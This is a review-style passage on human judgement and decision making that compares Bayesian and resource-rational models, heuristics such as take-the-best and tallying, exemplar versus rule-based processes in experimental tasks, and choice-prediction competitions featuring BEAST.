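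Suppose the weights estimated from the data alone are 0.6 and 0.2 for two unrelated cues, each with a standard error of 0.2. With an η of 0.2, the learner's estimates are 0.31 and 0.16, so the first cue counts nearly twice as much as the second. With an η of 0.05, they are 0.055 and 0.043, and the first counts only 26% more. With an η of 0.01, they are 0.0085 and 0.0082. Both weights shrink towards zero, but only their ratio affects how she compares two options, and that ratio approaches 1. As η approaches zero, her strategy therefore becomes tallying, which gives every cue equal weight whatever the data show.

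For take-the-best, Parpart and colleagues use a different prior, which makes the learner ignore how the cues are related. As this prior gets stronger, the learner's weights come to depend only on each cue's validity. They then add a rule that the cue with the strongest output decides alone. This derivation is less impressive than the one for tallying, because the prior produces the order of the cues but not the decision to stop at the first. With a different final rule, the same model becomes tallying.

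Some models between ordinary regression and the heuristics use all the information but give it less weight. Some intermediate model did best on each of the 20 data sets that Czerlinski and colleagues had used to show the strength of simple rules, whatever the amount of training data. Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely if ever the best solution.

This result is a good answer to the claim that simplicity itself makes people more accurate, but it is less useful to someone who has to decide. Parpart and colleagues tried many strengths of prior and looked for the one that did best on the test questions, so some intermediate strength was always likely to beat the two extremes. Someone facing a new problem has to find a suitable strength first. The result also doesn't show how that person decides. She may use a heuristic because it approximates an intermediate model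 with less computation, or she may weigh all the information lightly in a way that looks like a heuristic.

### Why probability judgements don't add up

People's stated probabilities often break the rules of probability, which seems fatal to the idea that they calculate with them. In 2020 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater offered an explanation, the Bayesian sampler. A person judges how likely an event is by imagining or recalling N cases and counting how many contain it. With a small N she might find none, and it would be rash to call the event impossible. So she adjusts the count as though she had also seen a few extra cases, β with the event and β without it:

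estimate = (cases with the event + β) / (N + 2β).

With an N of 5 and a β of 1, a person's average estimate is 21% for an event whose probability is 10%, and 79% for one whose probability is 90%. Her average estimates for an event and its opposite still add up to 100%. But suppose tomorrow has a 40% chance of rain, made up of a 20% chance of rain with wind and a 20% chance of rain without wind. Her average estimate is 43% for rain and 29% for each of the two parts, which add up to 57% before rounding.

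The model can also produce the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Combinations are harder to imagine, so a person may draw fewer cases and adjust her estimate more. If she draws five cases for an event with a probability of 10%, but only two for a combination with a probability of 8%, her estimates average 21% for the event and 29% for the combination.

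Averages like these can't confirm the mechanism. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had earlier proposed that people count correctly but sometimes misread a memory. If people misread one memory in seven, their average estimates for single events are exactly the same as with an N of 5 and a β of 1. Researchers therefore need other kinds of data to distinguish the two explanations. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), a successor to the model, applies the same sampling process to six measures, including choices, confidence and response times. It uses sampling methods that need only local knowledge of the possibilities, so a person can move from one case to a nearby one without considering them all.

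### Why extreme outcomes come to mind

A fair sample of possible outcomes can mislead when an unlikely outcome matters a great deal. Lieder and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. The player has a 5 in 6 chance of a small thrill, worth 1, and a 1 in 6 chance of death, worth minus a billion. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would need to imagine 51 to be 99.99% sure of thinking of death at least once. If the probability of disaster were one in a million, they would need to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of thinking of it at all.

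Their remedy, utility-weighted sampling, is a form of importance sampling in which

chance of imagining an outcome ∝ its probability × |its utility − average utility|.

This scheme comes close to minimising the variance of the estimate among sampling schemes of its kind, but it introduces some bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton defend heuristics with the same trade-off. A person using this scheme to think about Russian roulette would almost certainly think of death first.

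Because extreme outcomes come to mind too often, the person has to give each one less weight in her estimate. When she chooses between two options, an outcome is more likely to come to mind the more the options differ in utility under it. The correction then cancels the size of that difference, so she only has to count how many imagined outcomes favour each option. Suppose she can have $1 for sure or a ticket that wins $99 one time in ten and otherwise loses $1. Lieder and colleagues calculate that winning comes to mind 86% of the time. If she imagines just two outcomes and counts, she chooses the ticket, which has the higher expected value, 84% of the time. If she instead drew two outcomes at their true probabilities and averaged them, she would choose it only 19% of the time.

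To test the theory, the researchers asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015 and how extreme each event was. After they excluded participants who failed attention checks, they found that people tended to overestimate an event's frequency more when the event was more extreme, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across events. The average estimate for murder was about 160 times the true figure, while people slightly underestimated headaches. But most of the extreme events were also rare, and people tend to overestimate rare events anyway.

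Experiments by Christopher Madan and colleagues avoid this problem, because every risky option had two equally likely outcomes. In the first, people learned by trial and error that one door gave a sure 20 points and a risky door gave 40 or 0. Other doors led to losses of up to 40 points, so 40 was the best outcome in the experiment and 0 was middling. People chose the risky door 45% of the time. The second experiment added 40 points to every outcome, so the former loss doors now offered the same choice between a sure 20 and a risky 40 or 0. But 0 was now the worst outcome and 40 was middling, and people took the risk only 14% of the time. Utility-weighted sampling gives 54% and 31%, which is a change in the right direction but too small.

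Prospect theory in its original form can't explain this, because it makes the weight of an outcome depend on its probability, and both outcomes had a probability of 50%. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (2011) found a related effect. People usually take more risks with losses than with gains when they read about even-odds gambles, but they did the opposite when they learned the outcomes from experience.

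Rare outcomes are harder for the theory to explain. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023) found that people neglected rare events when choosing from experience, though less so when the event was also extreme. Rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremity. If the mind chose its samples mainly to catch important outcomes, extremity should have had the larger effect. The results fit better with people drawing small samples from memory, with some bias towards extremes, than with an efficient search for the most important outcomes.

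### Learning systems trained on everyday problems

For all these models, someone has to decide what people expect of the world. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, tried to get those expectations from realistic problems. They had the language model Claude 2 invent thousands of tasks with plausible numbers, such as predicting weight from calorie intake. They then trained a neural network on these tasks, without showing it any human answers, until it could learn a new task from a few examples. This method, called meta-learning, approximates Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior.

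About 75% of the invented relationships between two quantities were straight lines, mostly rising. The network learned rising lines more easily than falling or curved ones, as people do. Shepard's six classification problems also had the same order of difficulty for the network as for people.

Jagadish and colleagues then checked their network for the shift that Smith and Minda had found, from answers that fit a prototype model to answers that fit an exemplar model. Both models fit the network's answers equally well at first, and the exemplar model fit better with practice. A network trained on problems from a hand-made formula showed no such shift. Since one learning procedure produced the whole pattern, the shift in people's answers doesn't have to mean that they switch from averages to examples. The network doesn't match people exactly, because people's early answers fit the prototype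 model better. On data from Devraj and colleagues' experiment, the network was the best model for an estimated 32% of people, compared with 24% for the generalized context model and 20% for a rule-based model.

The same approach reproduced simple rules. Earlier work by Marcel Binz and colleagues had found that people who know how the cues rank in importance rely on a single cue, while people who know only which way the cues point weight them equally. People who don't know either of these things give the cues different weights. Networks trained on each kind of task behaved the same way, so a simple rule can emerge from good statistical learning without anyone building it in.

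This supports the idea, shared by Gigerenzer, that people are well adapted to the problems they meet. It provides little evidence about limited resources, because Jagadish and colleagues put no limits on the model's memory or computation. The problems may also be less natural than intended, because the researchers told the language model that a psychologist wanted to run an experiment, which may have led it to produce the kind of task psychologists like. However, they compared the problems with real data sets and found similar statistics.

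### Can a resource account explain anything?

The most serious objection to this approach is that it can make any behaviour look rational. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis compared Bayesian explanations in psychology to just-so stories, because researchers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the utilities until a model fits. Resource-rational analysis lets them adjust the cost of thinking as well. If the fan recalls five games, they can assume that recalling each one costs her 1p. If she recalls only one, they can assume 2p, and if she recalls none, more than 8p.

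The fits of utility-weighted sampling partly support this charge. Lieder and colleagues estimated that people imagined 4 outcomes in Madan's experiments, 10 in a set of described gambles and 2 in another set of experiments with learned outcomes. Their estimates of the noise in people's utilities also varied more than tenfold. The theory didn't predict these numbers, though people may well sample more in some tasks than in others.

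*Resource-rational analysis* presents the approach as a solution to a similar problem, that infinitely many mechanisms can produce any observation. The approach rules out most of them by requiring a mechanism to be both efficient and feasible for the mind. Lieder and Griffiths also reply to their critics that the analysis is useful even if people are only roughly resource-rational. This is a reasonable defence of a research method, but it makes the claim about people harder to refute.

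A better defence is to estimate the time and effort that recall takes in one situation, then use that estimate to predict behaviour in another. If the fan recalls five games for a £1 prize, the account predicts that she will recall about 21 for £10, which could easily prove wrong. Lieder and colleagues did something close to this with the described gambles. They fitted their model to one set and predicted choices in 60 new problems. Its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for a later version of prospect theory and 0.144 for the priority heuristic.

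*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026) restates the view of heuristics proponents that the mind has a collection of simple strategies for different problems instead of a mechanism for optimising. If researchers can choose the strategy after seeing the behaviour, this view is no easier to refute than the view that people approximate probability calculation.

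The two positions do make different predictions when researchers commit to a particular rule. A person who tallies by fixed habit will keep giving every cue equal weight however much she learns, whereas someone with a strong but finite prior will gradually favour the better cues. Higher stakes should make a resource-rational person search further, but they don't affect a fixed stopping rule. The sharpest difference concerns the cues that take-the-best leaves out. According to *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* (2012), those cues never become active in the mind of a person who uses the rule. If so, changing them should not affect her choice, her confidence or the time she takes. If she instead weighs every cue, even lightly, changing them should affect all three at least a little, and enough of them together should be able to outweigh the best cue.

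## Experiments that tell examples, rules and weighing apart

Three shoppers will often buy the same product even if one follows her best expert, another weighs all the experts' ratings, and the third thinks of similar products she has owned. To tell these methods apart, researchers need options for which the methods lead to different choices, or evidence besides the choice itself, such as how long it took or what the shopper looked up.

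Accuracy on familiar items doesn't help. Juslin, Olsson and Olsson (2002), in *Cue Abstraction and Exemplars in Multiple-Cue Judgment*, explain why with a fictional "death bug" that varies in four features, such as long or short legs. One version of each feature makes the bug more poisonous:

toxicity = 50 + 4 × cue 1 + 3 × cue 2 + 2 × cue 3 + 1 × cue 4,

where a cue is 1 if the bug has the poisonous version and 0 if it doesn't. The 16 possible bugs range from 50 to 60 parts per million. A student who has worked out the four weights can judge every bug correctly, and so can one who has memorised all 16. Even if the formula fits her answers perfectly, she may never have added anything up.

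Juslin and colleagues therefore trained students on only 11 of the bugs, showing each one 20 times. They held back the most poisonous bug, the least poisonous one and three from the middle of the range. Afterwards the students judged all 16 without feedback. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.1, weighing the cues and averaging remembered bugs give different answers:

| Bug | In training? | True toxicity | Weighing the cues | Averaging remembered bugs |
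|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | Yes | 59 | 59 | 58.3 |
| 1111 | No | 60 | 60 | 57.3 |
| 1100 | Yes | 57 | 57 | 56.7 |
| 1011 | No | 57 | 57 | 53.8 |

A student who averages remembered bugs can't give an answer above 59, the highest toxicity she has seen. She judges the most poisonous bug safer than bug 1110, which exactly matches one she remembers. She also does worse on a new bug than on an equally poisonous familiar one. A student who has learned the right weights has none of these problems.

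Psychologists in this field call weighing cues a rule-based process because it uses knowledge about what each cue means. The formula for weighing gives the same answers as tallying when all the weights are equal, and the same answers as relying on a single cue when all the other weights are zero. The bug task therefore separates people who use stored cases from people who use knowledge about cues, whether they weigh the cues, tally them or rely on only one.

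### Poisons that add and poisons that multiply

Juslin and colleagues told half of their 64 students the exact toxicity after each training trial and told the other half only whether the bug was harmless or dangerous. Exact numbers make the weights much easier to find, because the formula has five unknowns (the starting value and the four weights) and five suitable bugs are enough to work them out. The labels "harmless" and "dangerous" would not determine the weights even if a student saw all 16 bugs.

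With the vaguer feedback, 81% of students showed signs of relying on remembered bugs, compared with 63% of those who saw numbers. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 32 students who saw numbers, the exemplar model best described 34%, weighing best described 41%, and neither described the other 25% well. Fitting a model only to the group's average answers would have hidden these differences.

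Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2003), in *The Additive Judge*, changed how the features combine. Half of their 80 students learned the additive formula, and half learned this one:

toxicity = 51 + 0.0009875 × exp(4 × cue 1 + 3 × cue 2 + 2 × cue 3 + 1 × cue 4).

In this version, each poisonous feature multiplies the amount of poison above 51. Adding the last feature to bug 1110 raises its toxicity from 59 to 72.75, but adding it to a bug with no other poisonous features raises toxicity by only about 0.002. In both versions, the bugs used in training ranged in toxicity from 51 to 59.

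When the features added up, students extrapolated well. The weighing model's predictions were typically off from their average answers by 0.32, and the exemplar model's by 0.43. When the features multiplied, the exemplar model's predictions were off by 0.49, while the weighing model's were off by 2.94 if it added the features and by 1.07 if it multiplied them correctly. These students judged the bug with a toxicity of 72.75 to be less poisonous than the one with 59. Caution can't easily explain that, because a student who understood the features but was reluctant to go above the numbers she had seen should have given both bugs about the same answer.

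Karlsson and colleagues argue that people add up cues one at a time, moving their estimate up or down at each step, and fall back on memory when adding doesn't work. To test this, they had students count words for living things while judging the bugs. If weighing cues needs more working memory than recalling cases, the distraction should have pushed students towards remembered cases. It made their answers slightly worse in both versions of the task but caused no clear switch to memory.

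*Non-linear Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, by Olsson, Enqvist and Juslin, reports two further experiments that also found strong signs of exemplar use when cues and toxicity were not linearly related. But multiplication may not be the only reason students relied on remembered examples. In the multiplicative version of the bug task, 8 of the 11 trained bugs had a toxicity below 51.5, so students had little chance to learn what most of the features did. That difficulty may have led them to use memory regardless of how the features combined.

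### When it is unclear what a cue means

Magnus Persson and Jörg Rieskamp expected that people would use examples more if they had to recall the cues from memory. In 2009 they taught people the symptoms of fictional patients, then showed them only the names of two patients and asked which was sicker. The exemplar model was the best-fitting model for only one of the 50 participants.

Bröder, Newell and Platzer (2010), in *Cue integration vs. exemplar-based reasoning in multi-attribute decisions from memory*, suspected that the symptoms were too easy to interpret, since anyone would guess that a patient with a fever is sicker than one without. They repeated the experiment with 162 people. Half learned whether each of four symptoms was present or absent. The other half learned which of two symptoms a patient had, such as fever or hypothermia, and had to find out which of the two meant a sicker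 patient. The statistical structure was the same for both groups.

Everyone first memorised the symptoms of 13 patients. They then compared six of them with feedback on who was sicker, and finally compared the other seven without feedback. Bröder and colleagues assigned each person to the strategy that best predicted her 105 final choices, or to guessing if even the best strategy was wrong more than 40% of the time. These are the totals for their three experiments:

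| Best description of the person | Symptom present or absent | One of two symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted-additive rule | 44% | 16% |
| Tallying | 36% | 15% |
| Take-the-best | 11% | 5% |
| Remembered examples | 2% | 37% |
| Guessing | 6% | 25% |
| Unclear | 0% | 2% |

In the first two experiments, people remembered the paired symptoms less well, which might have explained the result. In the third, Bröder and colleagues trained everyone until they could recall 90% of the symptoms, and the difference remained.

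The table probably makes people look more consistent than they were. The exemplar model predicted about two-thirds of the choices of the people assigned to it, where guessing would have predicted half. Weighing and tallying predicted roughly 90% of their users' choices when symptoms were present or absent. Many people who fitted the exemplar model best may have guessed part of the time, or used a strategy that wasn't on the list. One in four people given the paired symptoms was no more predictable than someone guessing.

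People also differ in how much they rely on examples or rules, for reasons that have little to do with the task. *Improving and Extending Models of Quantitative Judgments* (Izydorczyk, 2022) reviews studies in which children aged 9 to 11 relied on examples more than adults did, while people over 60 kept using rules even when the task favoured examples. People with better memory for past events also relied more on examples. In a 2014 study by Mark McDaniel and colleagues, people who looked for a rule in one task tended to do so in another.

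### Mixing the two

Izydorczyk describes an experiment by Bettina von Helversen, Stefan Herzog and Rieskamp that casts doubt on assigning each person a single strategy. People judged job candidates on education, motivation, skills and experience, and weighing these four cues described their answers well. But they also rated a new candidate higher if he looked like a strong candidate they had seen before, and lower if he looked like a weak one.

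Bröder, Gräf and Kieslich (2017), in *Measuring the relative contributions of rule-based and exemplar-based processes in judgment*, allow for such mixtures in a model called RulEx-J:

answer = α × answer from weighing + (1 − α) × answer from remembered cases.

The new bug 1011 has a toxicity of 57 according to the weights and 53.8 according to remembered bugs. A student with an α of 0.7 would answer 56. Researchers estimate α from many answers, and it ranges from 0 for someone who uses only remembered cases to 1 for someone who uses only the weights.

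To check that α measures what it should, the researchers told some people to look for a mathematical rule and others to memorise the cases. Izydorczyk reports that α shifted in the intended direction. The mixture can always fit known answers at least as well as either simpler model, because it includes both as special cases. Overall, it also predicted new judgements better than either model alone, which is more informative.

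A student with an α of 0.7 might blend the two processes every time, or she might weigh the cues on 70% of trials and rely on memory on the rest. We can't tell which from α alone, and her average answer for bug 1011 is 56 in both cases. Repeated answers to the same bug could in principle distinguish these possibilities, because a student who blends would stay near 56, while one who switches would sometimes answer about 57 and sometimes about 54.

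### Recalling the answer

A student who knows bug 1110 well can remember that its toxicity is 59 without averaging anything. Izydorczyk and Bröder (2021), in *Exemplar-based judgment or direct recall*, argue that researchers have confused such recall with judgement by similarity, and that this distorts their estimates of how people use examples.

The exemplar model multiplies similarity by a number for each mismatch, and this number causes the distortion. The model gives exactly 59 for bug 1110 only if the number is close to 0, so that no other memory counts. If a student simply recalls many of the bugs she trained on, fitting the model to her answers pushes the number towards 0. She then appears to ignore all but the closest matches, though she may draw on many memories when she judges a new bug.

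Izydorczyk and Bröder simulated people whose true number was 0.8. The usual method gave an average estimate of 0.44 when the simulated people recalled half of the trained cases exactly, and 0.17 when they recalled all of them. Real participants often recall many cases too. In one experiment, 47% of them gave the exact value for at least nine in ten trained cases. The researchers also reanalysed five real data sets and found that ignoring recall can bias the estimates and worsen the model's predictions. In their simulations, a model that gives each familiar case some chance of direct recall recovered the true number almost perfectly.

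Direct recall also weakens one of the two signs of exemplar use in the bug task. A student might recall the familiar bugs but weigh the cues of new ones. If her weights were slightly wrong, she would do better on familiar bugs without averaging similar cases. But she would still judge bug 1111 the most poisonous, so a failure to extrapolate is better evidence that people rely on similar cases.

### Eye movements and brain activity

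Eye movements give some evidence that people call particular cases to mind, which their answers alone can't show. Izydorczyk describes a 2019 study by Agnes Rosner and von Helversen, who showed job candidates in different parts of a screen during training. When people later judged a new candidate, they looked more at the places where similar candidates had appeared than at those where less similar ones had.

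Brain imaging can show whether people use different parts of the brain when they solve the same problem in different ways. Von Helversen, Karlsson and colleagues (2014), in *Neural substrates of similarity and rule-based strategies in judgment*, taught people two tasks with the same underlying structure, one to be solved by comparing cases with remembered ones and the other by a heuristic. In the 18 people they analysed, using remembered cases led to more activity in the anterior prefrontal and inferior parietal cortex, which the researchers link to retrieval and attention. Using the heuristic led to more activity in areas they link to control and to combining information. This supports the idea that the two processes differ, but the researchers had told people which one to use.

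Karlsson Wirebring, Stillesjö and colleagues (2018), in *A Similarity-Based Process for Human Judgment in the Parietal Cortex*, scanned people who had been taught a strategy and people who had chosen their own. They taught some people statements such as "green mandibles weakly imply high toxicity" and had others memorise six pictures of bugs. The people who chose their own strategy came from a group of 137 who did either an additive or a multiplicative version of the bug task. The researchers scanned 41 whose answers fitted the process that their version was meant to encourage.

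The precuneus, a region near the back of the brain that researchers associate with memory for past events, was more active in all four groups when people judged bugs than when they looked for dots on them. Across the 74 people in the final analysis, the more active this region was, the better the exemplar model fitted, with a correlation of 0.42. Karlsson Wirebring and colleagues conclude that people compare a new case with stored ones even while they follow a rule.

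The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive at best. People who followed a rule also had to remember what they had learned about the features, which could activate the same region. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between the groups, because people taught to use examples had more activity in the precuneus and gave answers that the exemplar model fitted better. A correlation within the rule-following groups alone would be more convincing.

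The precuneus seems to play some part in learning from examples. Stillesjö, Nyberg and Karlsson Wirebring (2019), in *Building Memory Representations for Exemplar-Based Judgment*, scanned 27 people while they learned a multiplicative bug task. Activity in the precuneus rose as the task became easier, but it should have fallen if the region only helped people attend to the features. People with more activity there also performed better after training.

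### Take-the-best against weighing

Changing the cues that take-the-best leaves out should affect only people who weigh them. If three weaker experts switch to the product that the best expert prefers, a shopper who weighs all the ratings should decide faster and with more confidence, because the evidence no longer conflicts.

*Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* describes experiments of this kind by Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch.

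A 2026 paper reports that most participants chose as if they took a weighted average of the cues. They needed only about 1.5 seconds, provided they could see all the information at once. Adding a cue that agreed with the rest sometimes made them faster, which shouldn't happen if people examine cues one after another.

Glöckner and Betsch explain this with a parallel constraint satisfaction model, a network with a node for each cue and each option. Activation spreads back and forth between the nodes until one option clearly leads, which takes less time when the cues agree. The weighing is largely automatic, so the shopper doesn't need the 27 deliberate steps it would take on paper. According to *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (2026), models of this kind have outperformed rival accounts of intuitive decisions.

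The way experimenters present the cues affects the result. In many studies, people have to uncover each cue separately so that researchers can record which ones they look at. A person who uncovers one cue and then chooses can't have weighed the others. But uncovering cues takes effort, so this method may encourage people to stop early.

Bröder, Newell and Platzer summarise earlier experiments that support this. People used take-the-best more when information was costly and when they had to recall the cues from memory, especially if they had to do something else at the same time. Their decision times then suggested that they went through the cues in sequence. Learning the cues as words also encouraged take-the-best, while learning them as pictures encouraged weighing and tallying. But having to recall cues from memory is not enough to make people use take-the-best. In Bröder, Newell and Platzer's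 own experiments, everyone had to recall the symptoms, yet take-the-best was the best description of only 13 of the 162 people.

Take-the-best also assumes that people look up the most valid cue first. Lawrence, Thomas and Dougherty (2018), in *Long-term serial position effects in cue-based inference*, tested this by having 22 students predict which of two companies would have the higher share price. After training, the students chose which cues to see. When allowed only one, they mostly chose one of the two most valid cues. But between two cues that were both right 71% of the time, they preferred the one that had tended to be right early in each block of training. The analysis treats repeated choices by the same student as independent, so this result is less certain than it appears. If it is correct, even people who follow a one-cue rule depend on memory to decide which cue to use.

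### From invented bugs to real birds

Nearly all of these experiments used invented objects, because the models require the cues as input and researchers don't know in advance which features people use when they look at a real animal. In *What is the airspeed velocity of an unladen swallow?*, Izydorczyk and Bröder (2023) derived the cues from similarity ratings. They had 97 people rate how similar pairs of birds looked in photographs, then used a statistical method that arranges the 32 birds in a space so that similar birds lie close together. Three dimensions worked best, and they seemed to reflect size, whether the bird lives on water or land, and whether it is round or slim.

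Izydorczyk and Bröder used these dimensions as cues in RulEx-J to replicate an earlier laboratory finding with judgements of how fast the birds fly. The finding was that people who learned by comparing two objects relied more on rules than people who learned the exact value of one object at a time. That makes sense, because a person who learns only which of two birds is faster has no speeds to average.

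The method had already worked on invented flowers, where ratings from 40 people recovered the four features the researchers had built in. The birds have no built-in features to check the results against, and their dimensions come from other people's average ratings, so any one person may use different cues. The birds are more realistic objects, but people still learned about them through repeated feedback in an experiment.

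The conditions below change how many people use each process, and rarely make everyone use the same one.

| Condition | Process it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cues add up and feedback is numerical | Weighing, by a small margin | Weighing described 41% of people best, examples 34% |
| Cues multiply each other's effects | Remembered examples | People failed to extrapolate |
| Feedback gives only a category | Remembered examples | 81% showed signs of using examples, against 63% with numbers |
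| It is obvious which way each cue points | Weighing or tallying | 80% weighed or tallied, 2% used examples |
| People must discover which way each cue points | Remembered examples | 37% used examples, 31% weighed or tallied |
| People learn by comparing two objects | Knowledge about cues | Experiments with invented objects and with birds |
| Looking up each cue is costly | Take-the-best | Choices and information search |
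| People recall cues they learned as words | Take-the-best | Choices and decision times |
| People recall cues they learned as pictures | Weighing or tallying | Choices |
| All cues are in view at once | Fast, automatic weighing | Choices in about 1.5 seconds, sometimes faster with an extra cue |

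## Which models predict human choices best

The bug task and the paired symptoms are unusual problems that researchers built because the theories make different predictions about them. They can't show which theory predicts best on problems that weren't chosen to separate the theories. Researchers have tested this in open competitions, where anyone can submit a model and the organisers score it on new problems.

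### Forecasting choices in new problems

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 competition, the larger of two. Each problem was a choice between two gambles for money. The organisers defined a space of possible problems by features such as the payoffs, their probabilities, the number of outcomes and whether the description included the odds. A program then drew new problems from this space, largely at random. The space also contains the problems behind 14 well-known anomalies, including Bernoulli's coin game.

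The participants, mostly students, made 25 choices in each problem. They got no feedback on the first five, and after each later choice they saw what both options had paid. In all, 926 people made 694,500 choices in 270 problems. Competitors could use the data from 210 of the problems, but had to submit a finished program before they saw the other 60, so they couldn't adjust it to fit those results. The program then had to predict what share of people would choose a given option in each block of five trials.

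The organisers ranked the models by mean squared error. They also converted this error into an equivalent number of observations, or ENO, which is the number of people one would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person as well as the model does. The average of n people misses the true average by a squared error of about V / n, where V is the variance between people. The model and the n people are therefore level when

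ENO = variance between people / squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average.

Suppose the variance is 0.135. A model that typically misses the true average by 10 percentage points has an ENO of 0.135 / 0.01 = 13.5, and one that misses by 5 points has an ENO of 54.

### How BEAST works

Ido Erev and colleagues developed BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, and it served as a baseline in both competitions. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, give its rule for gambles with stated odds. A person chooses option A over option B if

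One model predicts that a person will choose option A over option B when (expected value of A − expected value of B) + (average imagined outcome of A − average imagined outcome of B) + noise > 0.

The first bracket is ordinary calculation. For the second, the person imagines a few outcomes of each option, and each time she uses one of four sampling tools. The last column applies them to the choice between a 10% chance of 32 and 3 for sure:

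| Tool | What she imagines | Gamble against the sure 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | An outcome drawn with its stated probability | 32 in one draw out of ten, otherwise 0 |
| Uniform | Any outcome, as if all were equally likely | 32 in half of the draws |
| Contingent pessimism | The worst outcome, if the two options' worst outcomes differ enough | Always 0 |
| Sign | As for unbiased, but only whether it is a gain or a loss | A gain in one draw out of ten, against a certain gain |

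The gamble's expected value is higher by 0.2. If a woman imagines two outcomes, both with the unbiased tool, there is an 81% chance that neither is a win. The total is then 0.2 + 0 − 3 = −2.8, so she takes the 3 unless the noise reverses her choice. If she uses the uniform tool for one of the two draws, the chance of imagining no win falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. With one win the total is 0.2 + 16 − 3 = 13.2, and she will almost certainly gamble. The uniform tool is one of BEAST's explanations for why people who read the odds are often drawn to long shots.

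In each draw, BEAST applies the same level of luck to both options. Suppose one option pays 10 or 0 and the other pays 9 or −1, each with even odds. A lucky draw compares 10 with 9 and an unlucky one compares 0 with −1, so the first option always wins. If the decision maker drew the outcomes separately, the first option would lose a quarter of the time, when 0 came up against 9. Because each draw compares what she would get with what she would miss, BEAST is sensitive to anticipated regret. It tends to favour whichever option does better most of the time.

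BEAST leaves out the two main parts of prospect theory, a curve for the utility of money and weights for probabilities. Its four tools come from the idea, which Erev and Marx defend, that people classify a new situation by its similarity to past ones and do what worked there. For example, a person might expect the worst because a choice resembles one in which an opponent controlled the outcome. BEAST uses the tools in place of this process and doesn't store past situations or compute similarities, so even accurate predictions wouldn't show whether people really recall similar cases.

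### BEAST against older theories

Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with other theories on choices with stated odds and no feedback, the kind that prospect theory was designed to explain. They fitted the models' adjustable parameters to data from 182 problems and predicted choices in 48 others. One of the rivals was decision by sampling, in which people judge an amount by comparing it with others that come to mind. The 2019 preprint reports these results, with the typical miss calculated here as the square root of the mean squared error:

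| Model | Typical miss, in percentage points | ENO on its own | ENO as an input to machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 10 | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Prospect theory with random error | 14 | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Decision by sampling | 21 | 3.20 | 4.51 |
| Prospect theory without random error | 37 | 0.97 | 6.13 |
| Priority heuristic | 49 | 0.57 | 3.72 |

An ENO below 1 means that one person's choices would be a better guide than the model. Much of the priority heuristic's poor score comes from the fact that it usually predicts everyone will choose the same option. If only 60% do, it is off by 40 percentage points. Prospect theory without random error has the same problem, and adding random error raises its ENO from 0.97 to 7.24.

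The last column shows scores with part of this handicap removed. Each theory's prediction was one input to a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees and can learn how much weight to give the prediction. The priority heuristic then scored 3.72, but some of that score comes from the numbers describing each problem, which the forest also received.

The comparison was not quite even, because Plonsky and colleagues had also fitted BEAST to choices after feedback and to problems with unknown odds, while its rivals learned only from the 182 problems. Some of the competition organisers had also helped to develop BEAST, but the competitions were open to everyone, and BEAST did well in them too. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016) reports that variants of BEAST took the first 13 places among 25 entries in the 2015 competition.

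In 2022 Lisheng He, Pantelis Analytis and Sudeep Bhatia compared 58 models on 19 data sets and got a different result, with a version of prospect theory coming first. They left out BEAST because its predictions come from simulations instead of a formula, which makes it slow to fit. Agassi and Plonsky repeated the analysis with BEAST included, after removing four data sets that had mismatched records or repeated problems. They also added AdaBEAST, a version of BEAST that can use some of the biased tools more than others.

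Prospect theory still did best when the models were fitted to people's earlier choices and then predicted the same people's new choices. AdaBEAST came fifth on data sets that mixed gains and losses and tenth on those with only gains. But on the two data sets made up entirely of randomly selected problems, it beat all 58 models. Both versions of BEAST also improved when the models predicted the choices of people whose data had not been used to fit them. On the mixed data sets, both were then among the top three, with no reliable difference from prospect theory.

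The ranking of models depends on how the problems are chosen. The original BEAST did worst on data from studies in which researchers had chosen sets of gambles to shift people's preferences. Random problems are a fairer test of how well a model will predict choices across many gambles, but they may include few cases where two theories disagree.

AdaBEAST also drops the separate comparison of expected values. It relies only on imagined outcomes, but allows some people to imagine so many that the average outcome is close to the expected value. Its success suggests that a model can predict risky choices well without assuming that people calculate expected values or distort payoffs and probabilities as prospect theory describes.

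### Theory as an input to machine learning

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that many standard machine learning methods did poorly on the 2015 data when they were given only the numbers in each gamble, probably because there were too few problems to learn from. BEAST beat all of them, and the winner of that year's competition was a slightly extended version of BEAST that used no machine learning.

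The hybrid model that won in 2018 took as inputs the numbers describing each problem, BEAST's prediction, and features based on the ideas behind BEAST, such as how much more often one option pays better than the other. It combined them by gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. The hybrid had an ENO of 23.7. The runner-up, a model based heavily on BEAST with no machine learning, had 22.7, and the difference could easily be chance. The only entry without any behavioural theory came 16th out of 20, with 15.2. These scores cover choices with and without feedback, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

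The winning hybrid's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so machine learning mostly made small corrections to the theory. Plonsky and colleagues argue that BEAST's main mechanisms can therefore explain the hybrid's predictions. That is reasonable for a typical problem, but not for problems where the two models disagree.

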